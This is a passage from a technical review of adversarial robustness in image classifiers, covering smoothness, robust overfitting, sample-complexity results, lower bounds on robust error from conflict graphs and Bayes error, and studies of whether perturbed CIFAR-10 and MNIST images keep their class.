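In the proof, no score can change by more than 1 within a distance of r. Mathematicians call a function L-locally Lipschitz at radius r if, for every x′ within r of x and every class i,

$$|f(x)_i-f(x')_i|\le L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x')$$

The function in the proof satisfies this with L = 1/r. More generally, an attack of size ε, no larger than the radius, can change each score by at most Lε. If the winning class's score is more than 2Lε above every other score, the attack can't change the label. A trained network may fail because its scores change too fast near the data.

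Yang and colleagues tested this by estimating how fast the scores of trained networks change. For each test image, they searched the perturbation set for the point with the largest change in scores relative to its distance from the image, and then averaged over the n test images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in B_\infty(x_i,\varepsilon)}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

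The numerator sums the changes in all the scores. A lower result means a smoother function. The search ran ten steps of a PGD-like procedure, so it may have missed points where the function is steeper.

The comparison included gradient regularisation, which penalises a steep loss, and locally linear regularisation, which penalises a curved one. It also included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty, weighted by β, for differences between a network's predictions on an image and on its attacked copy. The last column below is accuracy under attack on training images minus that on test images, in percentage points.

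| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack | Estimated rate of change | Training minus test, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 0.00 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 | 4.50 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 3.94 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 44.60 |
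| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 42.65 |

The ordinary network has no robustness, and its scores change about 16 times as fast as those of the adversarially trained network. The smoothest network is also the most robust. This fits the theory, but smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained using TRADES with β = 1 was about twice as accurate under attack as the one trained using gradient regularisation, though the two were almost equally smooth.

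The rate of change is also hard to interpret without knowing how far the winning class leads in score. Doubling every score of a network doubles the rate without changing any predicted label. A large lead relative to the rate of change protects an image, but the table contains only the rate.

Too much smoothing can also lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 for the smaller of their two MNIST networks, the estimated rate fell from 7.83 to 2.87. Accuracy fell from 98.96 to 97.54 per cent on clean images and from 96.66 to 93.68 per cent under attack.

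### Robust on the training images only

The last column of the table shows a larger problem, the gap in robustness between training and test images. The adversarially trained network resisted the attack on about 93.5 per cent of the training images but on only 43.5 per cent of the test images. The function it learned is close to robust around the images it trained on, but most of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones. The ordinary network has a gap of zero only because it fails on every attacked image in both sets.

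Why does adversarial training succeed so well on the training images? Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, proved that it must, for a simple kind of network, if the training images are far enough apart. They scaled every image to length 1 and considered networks with one hidden layer. Let ρ be the ℓ2 attack budget and δ the smallest ℓ2 distance between any two training images, whether or not they share a label. If

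$$\delta(\delta-2\rho)\ge\gamma>0$$

and the network is wide enough, then with high probability adversarial training from a random start brings the loss on attacked training images below any chosen target.

The required width grows as a polynomial in (n/e)^(1/γ), where n is the number of training images and e is the target loss. This width is manageable if γ is around 1. But if δ were 0.2 and ρ were 0.05, γ could be at most 0.02, so the exponent 1/γ would be at least 50 and the required width would be far larger than that of any real network. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what is possible than for estimating how large a network has to be.

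The proof starts from a function that has one bump for each training image, with a height equal to that image's label, and then shows that a wide network can approximate this function. The proof doesn't require similar images to have similar labels. It would work equally well with random labels, even though there would then be nothing to learn about new images. Separation can therefore make robust memorisation of the training set possible without helping on the test set.

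Longer adversarial training can reduce a network's test accuracy under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then falls significantly as training continues. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Stopping early is the obvious remedy, but Yang and colleagues describe it as only a partial solution.

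Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. It clearly helped on SVHN. With adversarial training, dropout raised test accuracy under attack from 54.17 to 57.90 per cent and reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 25.74 to 6.48 points. The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. The table includes robust self-training, a method that balances clean against robust accuracy, which Yang and colleagues used with labelled images only. Accuracy on attacked training images is the test accuracy plus the gap.

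| Method, CIFAR-10 | Attacked training images, without → with dropout | Attacked test images, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.45% → 87.12% | 43.51% → 43.07% |
| Robust self-training | 85.29% → 73.31% | 41.75% → 40.24% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.23% → 78.81% | 48.58% → 52.32% |

Dropout narrowed the gap in all three cases, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. Only TRADES became more robust on the test images. On CIFAR-10, the estimated rate of change rose with dropout from 26.23 to 31.59 for adversarial training and from 23.80 to 34.45 for robust self-training, although Yang and colleagues write that dropout makes the functions smoother for all the methods. The experiment confirms that generalisation is a serious problem but gives only limited support to dropout as a solution.

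More training data has helped much more. Among the RobustBench entries for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, a 2020 model without extra data has 57.14 per cent robust accuracy, a 2021 model with one million generated images has 64.20, and a 2023 model with 50 million has 70.69. The training recipes also changed, so the extra images don't explain the whole gain. Image quality also seems to matter, since a 2021 entry with 100 million generated images reached only 66.10 per cent. The current leader used 300 million. If the classes in CIFAR-10 were too close together, adding training images could not have raised robust accuracy this far.

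### Distances within a class

A robust classifier has to assign labels in the large regions between training images. It would help if images of the same class were close together, because a new image would then tend to lie near a training image with the right label. Park and colleagues call a dataset aligned if the largest distance within any class is smaller than the smallest distance between classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake on such data, since every training image of the right class is closer to a new image than any training image of a wrong class.

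Real images are far from aligned. Some pairs of CIFAR-10 images of the same class are about 51.7 apart in ℓ2, roughly 18 times the smallest distance between classes that Park and colleagues measured. In ℓ∞, all five datasets they examined contain images of the same class at a distance of 1, the largest possible. Two images are this far apart whenever a single colour value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A dataset with such a pair cannot be aligned in ℓ∞, because its classes would have to be more than 1 apart.

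This helps to explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier does so badly on CIFAR-10. Of the norms Park and colleagues tried there, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute differences) gave the highest accuracy, at only 39.59 per cent.

However, their measurements inside trained networks are evidence against their conclusion that robustness and accuracy must conflict in pixel space. They applied the nearest-neighbour rule to a network's features, the values in the last layer before its final decision. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the rule classified 92.65 per cent of the test images correctly, almost the same as the network's own 92.87 per cent. Yet the features are not aligned either, since the smallest ℓ1 distance between features of different classes was 1.36, while distances within a class reached 23.5. A simple rule can therefore be very accurate on data that fail the alignment test badly,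 so failing it in pixel space doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy.

Attacks succeed mostly by moving an image's features to where the network places another class. In the ordinary network, the features of attacked test images were always closest to those of a training image from a wrong class. In an adversarially trained network, giving each attacked image the label of the training image with the closest features was right 47.82 per cent of the time, close to the network's own accuracy of 49.18 per cent.

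Park and colleagues then trained networks to pull together the features of images that share a class, including attacked copies, and to push different classes apart. With ResNet-18, a fairly small network, their method reached 91.01 per cent accuracy on clean images and 52.05 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77 and 38.15 per cent for their version of adversarial training. That baseline is rather weak, as RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from 2022 that reached 52.48 per cent under AutoAttack without extra data, though only 85.71 per cent on clean images. So at about the same level of robustness, how much clean accuracy a network loses depends a good deal on how it is trained.

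### How many examples robustness needs

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied whether a better algorithm could find the robust classifier from the same number of images. They considered linear classifiers, which divide the space with a flat boundary, and assumed that some flat boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. Earlier proofs that robustness requires more data had mostly used classes that overlap or lie close together, so they couldn't distinguish the difficulty of learning a robust classifier from the difficulty caused by poorly separated classes.

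Let d be the number of dimensions and n the number of training examples. For any learning algorithm, Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that there are distributions of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least

$$c\,\frac{d}{n}$$

for some constant c > 0. On the same distributions, a standard algorithm that places the boundary as far as possible from the training examples has an expected ordinary error of at most a constant times 1/n. Its constant depends on how widely the data spread relative to the gap between the classes, but not on d. The result holds for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and every other ℓp norm with p greater than 1.

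Many flat boundaries separate the two classes, and a learner that finds any one of them will be accurate. But if the classes are only just far enough apart for robustness at radius r, only one boundary is perfectly robust, and even a slight tilt brings it within r of some images. To find that boundary, the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number of examples required grows with the dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. If the theorem's constant c were 1, a robust error of 1 per cent would require at least 307,200 examples in such a case, about six times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. This is only an illustration, because the theorem doesn't give the value of c.

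Extra room between the classes removes the problem. Suppose a flat boundary exists that stays clear of every perturbation set by a further margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that attacks each training example in turn and adjusts the boundary whenever the attack succeeds. Its expected robust error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{D}{\gamma_r}\right)^2$$

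where D is the largest distance between any two points in the perturbation sets and γ_r is the extra margin, both measured in ℓ2. The dimension no longer appears separately, but the bound grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero.

CIFAR-10's nearest-neighbour critical radius is more than three times the budget, but that doesn't put it in the easy case. The margin in this bound is the distance to a flat boundary, while the measured separation is the distance between pairs of images. The boundary between cats and dogs may have to bend around many images to stay far enough from all of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their upper bound to some curved boundaries, but not to neural networks, and we can't tell from the separation how complicated a robust boundary for CIFAR-10 has to be. Even in the linear case, where a perfect robust classifier with a flat boundary is guaranteed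 to exist, a learner may need far more examples to find it than to find an accurate one. The existence of a robust classifier therefore doesn't imply that anyone can learn it from the available data.

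## What is the lowest possible error once perturbation sets overlap?

A dataset stops being adversarially separable as soon as two of its images conflict, meaning that they belong to different classes and their perturbation sets overlap. But a single conflict may cause a classifier to get only one image wrong under attack. A more useful measure is the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on the data, where robust error is 100 per cent minus robust accuracy. This error is zero for separable data and rises as more perturbation sets overlap. It depends only on the images, their labels and the attack budget, so computing it doesn't require training a network.

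### Two classes

A conflict graph has a point for each image and a line between each cat and dog that are in conflict. No classifier can be robust on both images joined by a line.

The number of lines alone doesn't determine how many images a classifier must get wrong. Suppose there are three cats and three dogs. If one dog conflicts with all three cats, there are three lines, but a classifier can misclassify that dog and get the other five images right. If each dog conflicts with a different cat, there are still three lines, but the classifier must get at least three images wrong, one from each pair.

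Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to compute the exact minimum number of errors. It equals the size of a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines that share no images. The classifier must get at least one image wrong for each line in the matching, so it can't make fewer errors than that. By the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, in a graph with two sides, some set of the same number of images touches every line. If the classifier gets those images wrong, no conflicts remain among the others, and it can label all of their perturbation sets correctly.

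The general version of this result uses optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Suppose the two classes are equally common. Pair every cat with a dog, at a cost of 0 if they conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest possible average cost, the lowest robust error is

$$L^*=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

For example, if there are 2,000 images of each class and at most 200 conflicting pairs can be formed without reusing an image, then C is 0.9 and the lowest error is 5 per cent, or 200 of the 4,000 images. To compute C, a program measures the distance between every cat image and every dog image, sets the cost of each pair to 1 if the distance exceeds 2ε and to 0 otherwise, and passes the table of costs to a standard assignment algorithm.

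Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, express the same quantity as a separation function. Let M₋ and M₊ be the sets of images in the two classes. The function S(t) is the smallest probability mass that has to be removed so that the remaining images of different classes are at least t apart:

$$S(t)=\inf_{E:\ d(M_-\setminus E,\ M_+\setminus E)\,\ge\, t}\Pr(X\in E),\qquad L^*(\varepsilon)=S(2\varepsilon)$$

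In a finite dataset, the classwise distance is the largest t for which the separation function S(t) is zero. At larger distances, S(t) is the share of the data that would have to be removed to eliminate all conflicts. For two classes, it cannot exceed half the share of images with a conflict, because each line in a matching connects two such images and no two lines share an image. It can be far smaller, as with the dog that conflicted with three cats.

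Głuch and Urbanke also describe how to make an accurate classifier robust by cutting the space into small random cells and giving each cell the label the original classifier most often gives to images there. Their error bound includes the term 2S(dε/α), where d is the number of dimensions and α has to be small because it is also a separate error term. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the classes would have to be more than 1,536 apart, but no two valid images are more than about 55 apart. The bound is therefore useless for raw pixels, though it improves if the images occupy a region with far fewer effective dimensions.

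### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the lowest possible error can depend on which larger groups of images conflict, as well as which pairs do. The perturbation sets of three images may overlap in pairs without any picture belonging to all three. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, therefore use a conflict hypergraph, whose hyperedges are sets of images from different classes whose perturbation sets all share a picture. Each single image is also a hyperedge.

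They let the classifier give each picture a probability for every label, which amounts to choosing the label at random with those probabilities. Let q_v be the lowest probability of the correct label anywhere in the perturbation set of image v. At a picture shared by several images of different classes, the probabilities of all labels sum to 1, so the values of q for those images can't sum to more than 1. Let p_v be the weight of image v in the data, and let B be a table with one row per hyperedge and one column per image, containing 1 where the image belongs to the hyperedge and 0 elsewhere. The highest possible robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program:

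$$1-L^*=\max_q\ p\cdot q\quad\text{subject to}\quad q\ge 0,\ \ Bq\le 1$$

For every q that meets these conditions, there is a classifier that achieves it. At each picture, the classifier gives each label a probability equal to the largest q among the images of that class that can be perturbed into the picture. The images that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities sum to at most 1, and any remainder can go to an arbitrary label.

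Consider three images from three classes, each with weight 1/3. If they overlap only in pairs, the conditions are

$$q_u+q_v\le1,\qquad q_u+q_w\le1,\qquad q_v+q_w\le1$$

Adding the three pairwise conditions gives 2(q_u + q_v + q_w) ≤ 3, so the accuracy is at most 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2. Setting all three values to 1/2 reaches this limit, so the lowest error is 1/2. If all three perturbation sets share a picture, the condition is q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1, so the accuracy is at most 1/3 and the lowest error is 2/3.

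Dai and colleagues present their formulas for both cases as losses, but their linear program shows that the formulas give accuracies. For example, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the formulas give 0.8, even though a classifier that always returns the first image's label has a loss of 0.2.

Randomness helps when the perturbation sets of the three images overlap only in pairs. A classifier that chooses labels at random can reach an accuracy of 1/2, while one that always gives the same picture the same label can be robust on only one of the three images, for an accuracy of 1/3. With two classes, random choices never improve on the best fixed labels.

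The same program can be read from the attacker's side. Its dual is

$$\min_z\ \sum_e z_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge 0,\ \ B^{\top}z\ge p$$

z_e is the amount of probability that the attacker sends from each image in hyperedge e to their shared picture. The classifier can be right about only one of the classes there, so that picture adds at most z_e to its accuracy. The condition on z requires the attacker to send all of each image's weight somewhere. When the three images overlap only in pairs, the attacker sends half of each image's weight to each of its two shared pictures. Each z_e is then 1/6, and the total is 1/2, which is also the accuracy the classifier can guarantee. When all three share a picture, the attacker always produces that picture, and the total is 1/3.

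The norm determines which of these cases can occur. In ℓ2, the perturbation sets are balls. If three images lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, any two balls meet once ε reaches 1, but all three meet only when ε reaches the distance from the corners to the centre, 2/√3 (about 1.155). The best possible accuracy is 1/2 when ε is between these two values, and 1/3 once all three balls meet.

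In ℓ∞, if each pair of three perturbation sets overlaps, all three share at least one image. Each set is a box, so each colour value can vary independently within a range. If each pair of three ranges overlaps, the highest lower end is no greater than the lowest upper end, so some value lies in all three. Choosing such a value for every colour value gives an image that is in all three sets.

### Bounds for whole datasets

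A ten-class problem on CIFAR-10 has about 10³⁷ sets of images that could be hyperedges, which is too many to check, so Dai and colleagues bound the lowest possible error from below and above.

The lower bound uses only hyperedges with at most m images. This removes conditions from the linear program, so the computed error can fall but not rise. It is as if the classifier received a list of m labels that includes the right one. In the example where three images share a picture, using only pairs would give a lowest error of 1/2 instead of the correct 2/3.

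The upper bound comes from finding many images with no conflicts among them, since a classifier can be robust on all of these at once. Put the images in random order and keep each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. An image with d conflicts survives with probability 1/(d + 1), so some conflict-free set contains at least

$$\sum_v \frac{1}{d_v+1}$$

images. This is the Caro–Wei theorem. Dai and colleagues use a weighted version, which favours images with high values of q in the solution for pairs.

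For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, the lower bound from pairs took about three minutes to compute. Including sets of three took almost three hours, and the computation with sets of four hadn't finished after a day. The larger sets made little difference at the budgets where they could be tested. At a budget of 3, including about 3 million sets of three and 10 million sets of four didn't change the lower bound. At small budgets, the upper and lower bounds were close together, so the bound from pairs is a good estimate of the minimum error. The upper bound rises sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the true minimum is much less certain above those budgets.

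### Where the lowest error leaves zero

The lowest possible error rises above zero as soon as the perturbation sets of the closest two images from different classes overlap. Based on the smallest ℓ2 distances that Kienitz and colleagues measured, this happens at a budget of about 1.2 for MNIST and 1.4 for CIFAR-10. But one overlapping pair among 50,000 images adds only 0.002 percentage points to the error.

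In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) calculated the lowest possible loss for the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and for cats and horses in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images per class. This loss became noticeable only at an ℓ2 budget of around 3.0 for MNIST and 4.0 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is eight times the usual budget of 0.5.

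Once the lowest possible error starts to rise, it rises quickly. The table gives the values that Dai and colleagues computed for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. For comparison, always guessing the same digit would give an error of about 67 per cent.

| ℓ2 budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | Test images, 1,000 per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
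| 3.0 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4.0 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

A few pairs of classes account for much of the loss. On MNIST at a budget of 3, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 conflict far more than any others. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the bird/deer pair conflicts most, followed by bird/frog and deer/frog. These three animals also have the smallest average distances to the nearest image of another class, between 8.2 and 8.7, compared with 10.9 for trucks. An average bird or deer therefore has its first conflict at a budget a little above 4.

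In ℓ∞, the classes stay separate up to larger budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues' 2019 experiments used 2,000 images from each of classes 3 and 7. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error was zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times 8/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

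### How far trained models are from the limit

Adversarially trained networks fall far short of these limits, even on their own training images. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network's error under attack on those images never fell much below 60 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, by contrast, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified most of its training images correctly under attack. At larger budgets, the difficulty therefore begins with fitting the training images.

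Dai and colleagues tried two remedies. They used larger networks, which helped only at a budget of 1.0, the smallest they plotted. They also removed the training images that even the best possible classifier can't label reliably, but at a budget of 3 this raised the error over the full training set from 57 to 64 per cent.

For two classes, how close training comes to the lowest possible loss depends on which loss is measured. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues studied cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. On Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 4.6, the lowest possible cross-entropy was 0.305, and adversarial training reached 0.349 on the training images. Training on modified probabilities from the best possible classifier, instead of treating each label as certain, lowered the network's loss to 0.326. The gap in ordinary error was much larger,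 so a network can come close to the limit on its training loss and still make many avoidable mistakes.

Networks with certified robustness also fall short of the lowest possible error. According to Dai and colleagues, the best certified models had an error of 27 per cent on MNIST at a budget of 1.52 and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 1.0. They give the lowest possible error as zero at those budgets, and also at 2.0 on both datasets. The zero for MNIST at 2.0 must be rounded, because the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone force errors on more than 0.1 per cent of the whole training set, but the gap is still very large.

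### Estimates based on class densities

All these limits treat a finite set of images as if it were the whole population. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) instead estimate how likely each class is to produce any given image. From this they calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49 per cent. The best method in their comparison, from 2023, reached 62.84 per cent, so if this limit is right, later methods can improve on it by at most 4.65 percentage points.

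Their argument begins with the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can have without an attack:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid x)\Big]$$

The lowest possible error is above zero when the same picture can come from two classes. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog.

To include the attack, they spread the probability of each image evenly over its perturbation set and prove that the Bayes error of the resulting distribution is at least as high as that of the original. This Bayes error is a sound lower limit on robust error, since a random change to an image can't cause more error than the worst change. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart and each image has only one possible label, the spread-out classes don't overlap and the limit is zero, which is consistent with the conflict graph.

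The disagreement comes partly from Zhang and Sun's stricter definition of robustness. Suppose a picture's correct label is "cat" 99 per cent of the time and "dog" 1 per cent. Under the usual definition, a classifier that answers "cat" is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Zhang and Sun also require that no image within the perturbation budget have a possible label that differs from the classifier's answer. Since "dog" is possible, the picture counts as a failure every time. With K classes, this requirement makes the lowest robust error at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, and usually more.

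They acknowledge that researchers don't measure certified accuracy this way, and they give another formula for the usual definition. But that formula can give a positive error when the true minimum is zero. Suppose each picture is a single number, with cats spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and dogs from 0.6 to 1, and the budget is 0.09. A classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.5 makes no mistakes under attack, but the formula still gives a lowest error of about 3.4 per cent. It treats the altered pictures as new images and requires the classifier to be robust around those too, which in effect lets the attacker alter each picture twice.

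Zhang and Sun estimate the class densities with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each training image and adds up the bumps for each class. The bumps have to be wide enough to cover new images, but pixel distance is a poor guide to class on CIFAR-10, so wide bumps will mix the classes. The estimated overlap may therefore be due more to the use of pixel distance than to any real ambiguity in the images.

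*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a classifier that only has to be right on most of the perturbation set instead of all of it. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but this limit corresponds to the limit for full robustness over a much smaller perturbation set.

### Why finite samples can hide overlap

The conflict graph errs in the opposite direction, because a finite sample can make overlapping classes look separate. Bhagoji and colleagues solved one case exactly in 2019. Suppose two equally common classes are bell-shaped clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, centred at μ and −μ. For an ℓ2 attacker, the lowest robust error is

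$$L^*(\varepsilon)=Q\big(\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If μ has length 2, the lowest error is 2.3 per cent without an attack, 15.9 per cent at a budget of 1 and 50 per cent at a budget of 2, where the classifier can only guess.

If we now draw 5,000 points from each cloud in 3,072 dimensions, random variation in so many directions puts two typical points about 78 apart, and practically no pair will be closer than 60. The conflict graph would therefore still give a lowest error of zero at a budget of 30, fifteen times the budget at which no classifier can do better than guessing. In 2021 tests on similar data, Bhagoji and colleagues found that this gap between the lowest error for a sample and for the population grows with the number of dimensions. Photographs are far more regular than these clouds, so the gap for CIFAR-10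 is probably smaller, but nobody knows how large it is.

Adding images raises the lowest possible error, as the MNIST table shows. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the share of pairs that conflict stays about the same as the sample grows, so each image conflicts with more of the others. Suppose one pair in 100,000 conflicts. With 5,000 images per class, there are about 250 conflicts, and the lowest error is at most 2.5 per cent. With 500,000 images per class, each image has five conflicts on average, and the lowest error could be far higher.

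Trained networks provide a check that does not require class densities or distances between images. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent at 8/255. If attacks find nearly all its mistakes, the lowest possible error on new images is at most about 26 per cent, whereas Zhang and Sun's ceiling implies an error of at least 32.5 per cent. For that ceiling to hold at 8/255 or any smaller budget, the attacks would have to miss mistakes on about 6 per cent of the test images. This is possible, but when researchers adapted an attack to a modified version of the network, the modified network's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

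## Does an image keep its class everywhere within the attack budget?

The limits on robust accuracy above assume that an attacked image still belongs to its original class. Distances between dataset images can't confirm this, because they leave out the unlabelled pictures in between. Suppose again that each picture is a single number, with a cat at 0.2, a dog at 0.8 and a budget of 0.15. The attacker can move the cat up to 0.35 and the dog down to 0.65, so the two perturbation sets stay 0.3 apart. But if people see a dog in every picture above 0.3, the attacker can turn the cat picture into a dog picture. A classifier that is robust in the usual sense will still incorrectly label that picture a cat.

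In practice, some images do lose their original class within the attack budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks on the leading model seem to make the original class unrecognisable in several per cent of the test images. On MNIST at 0.3, attacks can change the digit that people see in at least a fifth of the images.

### Mixtures of neighbouring images

Kienitz and colleagues looked for possible class changes using only the dataset. For each image x, they took the d nearest images of another class, where d is the number of colour values, and considered every mixture of them. A mixture is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the set of all mixtures is called the convex hull. The distance from x to the nearest mixture is

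$$r'(x)=\min_{w}\Big\|x-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i\Big\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1$$

They repeated this for every other class and kept the smallest distance. The nearest mixture is called the projection of x. R* is the smallest r′ in the whole dataset.

For example, suppose a two-pixel image of a cat is at (0.2, 0.5) and two images of dogs are at (0.4, 1.0) and (0.4, 0.0). Each dog is about 0.54 from the cat, so half the nearest-neighbour distance is 0.27. But an equal mixture of the dogs, (0.4, 0.5), is only 0.2 from the cat. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the cat to that point, where no straight boundary separates it from both dogs.

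If the mixture still shows a cat, a robust boundary has to bend around it. If it shows a dog, the attack has changed the true class, and if it shows nothing recognisable, no label is right. In the last two cases, training on the mixture as a "cat" adds label noise (wrong labels) to the training data.

The table gives the results in ℓ2. A critical point is a projection whose distance from its image is less than half the smallest nearest-neighbour distance in the dataset.

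| Dataset | R* | Half the nearest-neighbour distance | Critical points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 1.375 | 132 |
| SVHN | 0.255 | 0.788 | 2,501 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0 |
| MNIST | 1.654 | 1.199 | 0 |

The SVHN values are uncertain because Kienitz and colleagues give two values each for R* (the second is 0.525) and half the nearest-neighbour distance. R* is smaller than half the nearest-neighbour distance in both versions, so the comparison still holds, but the limit differs by a factor of two between them.

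For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the mixtures are too far away to lower the limit set by the nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, R* is less than half that limit, but still slightly above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. When Kienitz and colleagues shrank the images from 32 × 32 to 30 × 30 pixels, R* fell to 0.486.

### Does a budget above R* make labels wrong?

Kienitz and colleagues conclude that R* is the largest budget for robust training on these datasets that doesn't add label noise. That conclusion is too strong, at least for CIFAR-10.

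R* is a minimum, so a single image can determine it. CIFAR-10 has 450,000 projections, one from each training image to each of the nine other classes, and only 132 of them are critical. By a different criterion, 26,608 projections (about 6 per cent) are too short, because they are shorter than half the distance from their own image to its nearest neighbour in the other class. Either way, a budget slightly above R* affects very few images.

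The critical points usually do not show another class either. Most are strongly blurred versions of the original image with no clearly recognisable object, as one would expect from averaging many photographs. The original images were probably already smooth and low in contrast, because the changes are too small to blur a sharp photograph much. A distance of 0.578 corresponds to a typical difference of under 3 colour steps per value, and 1.375 to about 6.

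The step from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is even weaker. An attacker who changes k colour values by ε each makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√k, which exceeds R* once k is greater than (R*/ε)². For CIFAR-10, this takes about 340 values at 8/255 and 1,360 at 4/255. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that 4/255 is safe because an image has only 1,024 pixels, but they calculated R* from all 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, three times R*. Changing every value by 4/255 gives 0.87, which is still greater than R*, so even half the usual budget would be too large by this test.

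However, length alone doesn't determine whether a change moves an image towards another class. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, up or down at random, the change also has a length of about 1.74, but the result is the same picture with faint noise.

A small test with people supports this. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to CIFAR-10 images that left a network's correct answer unchanged. Five people then classified these images and images with random noise of the same ℓ2 length.

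| ℓ2 length of the change | People's accuracy, altered images | People's accuracy, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% |

When the changes had a length of 2.5, more than four times R*, people recognised the altered images about as well as the originals. Each figure for altered images rests on only 12 to 19 judgements, so small differences mean little. The test also can't rule out more damaging changes of the same length, because Borji's method searched for changes that kept the network's answer rather than ones that would mislead people.

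### Digits that change class

An adversarial example usually changes a model's answer but not the image's true class. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described the opposite failure, in which the true class changes but the model's answer does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for changes in the true class of MNIST images within a fixed budget.

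Their program started from a test digit and searched the dataset for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then used the difference between the two digits to alter the test digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

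| ℓ∞ budget | Class changed by the program | Class changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

No unaltered digit met this criterion. MNIST is still adversarially separable at a budget of 0.3, but people saw about a quarter of the hand-altered digits as a different digit. These percentages are lower limits, since a more skilful editor might have succeeded with more images. The study did not test the smaller budget of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used.

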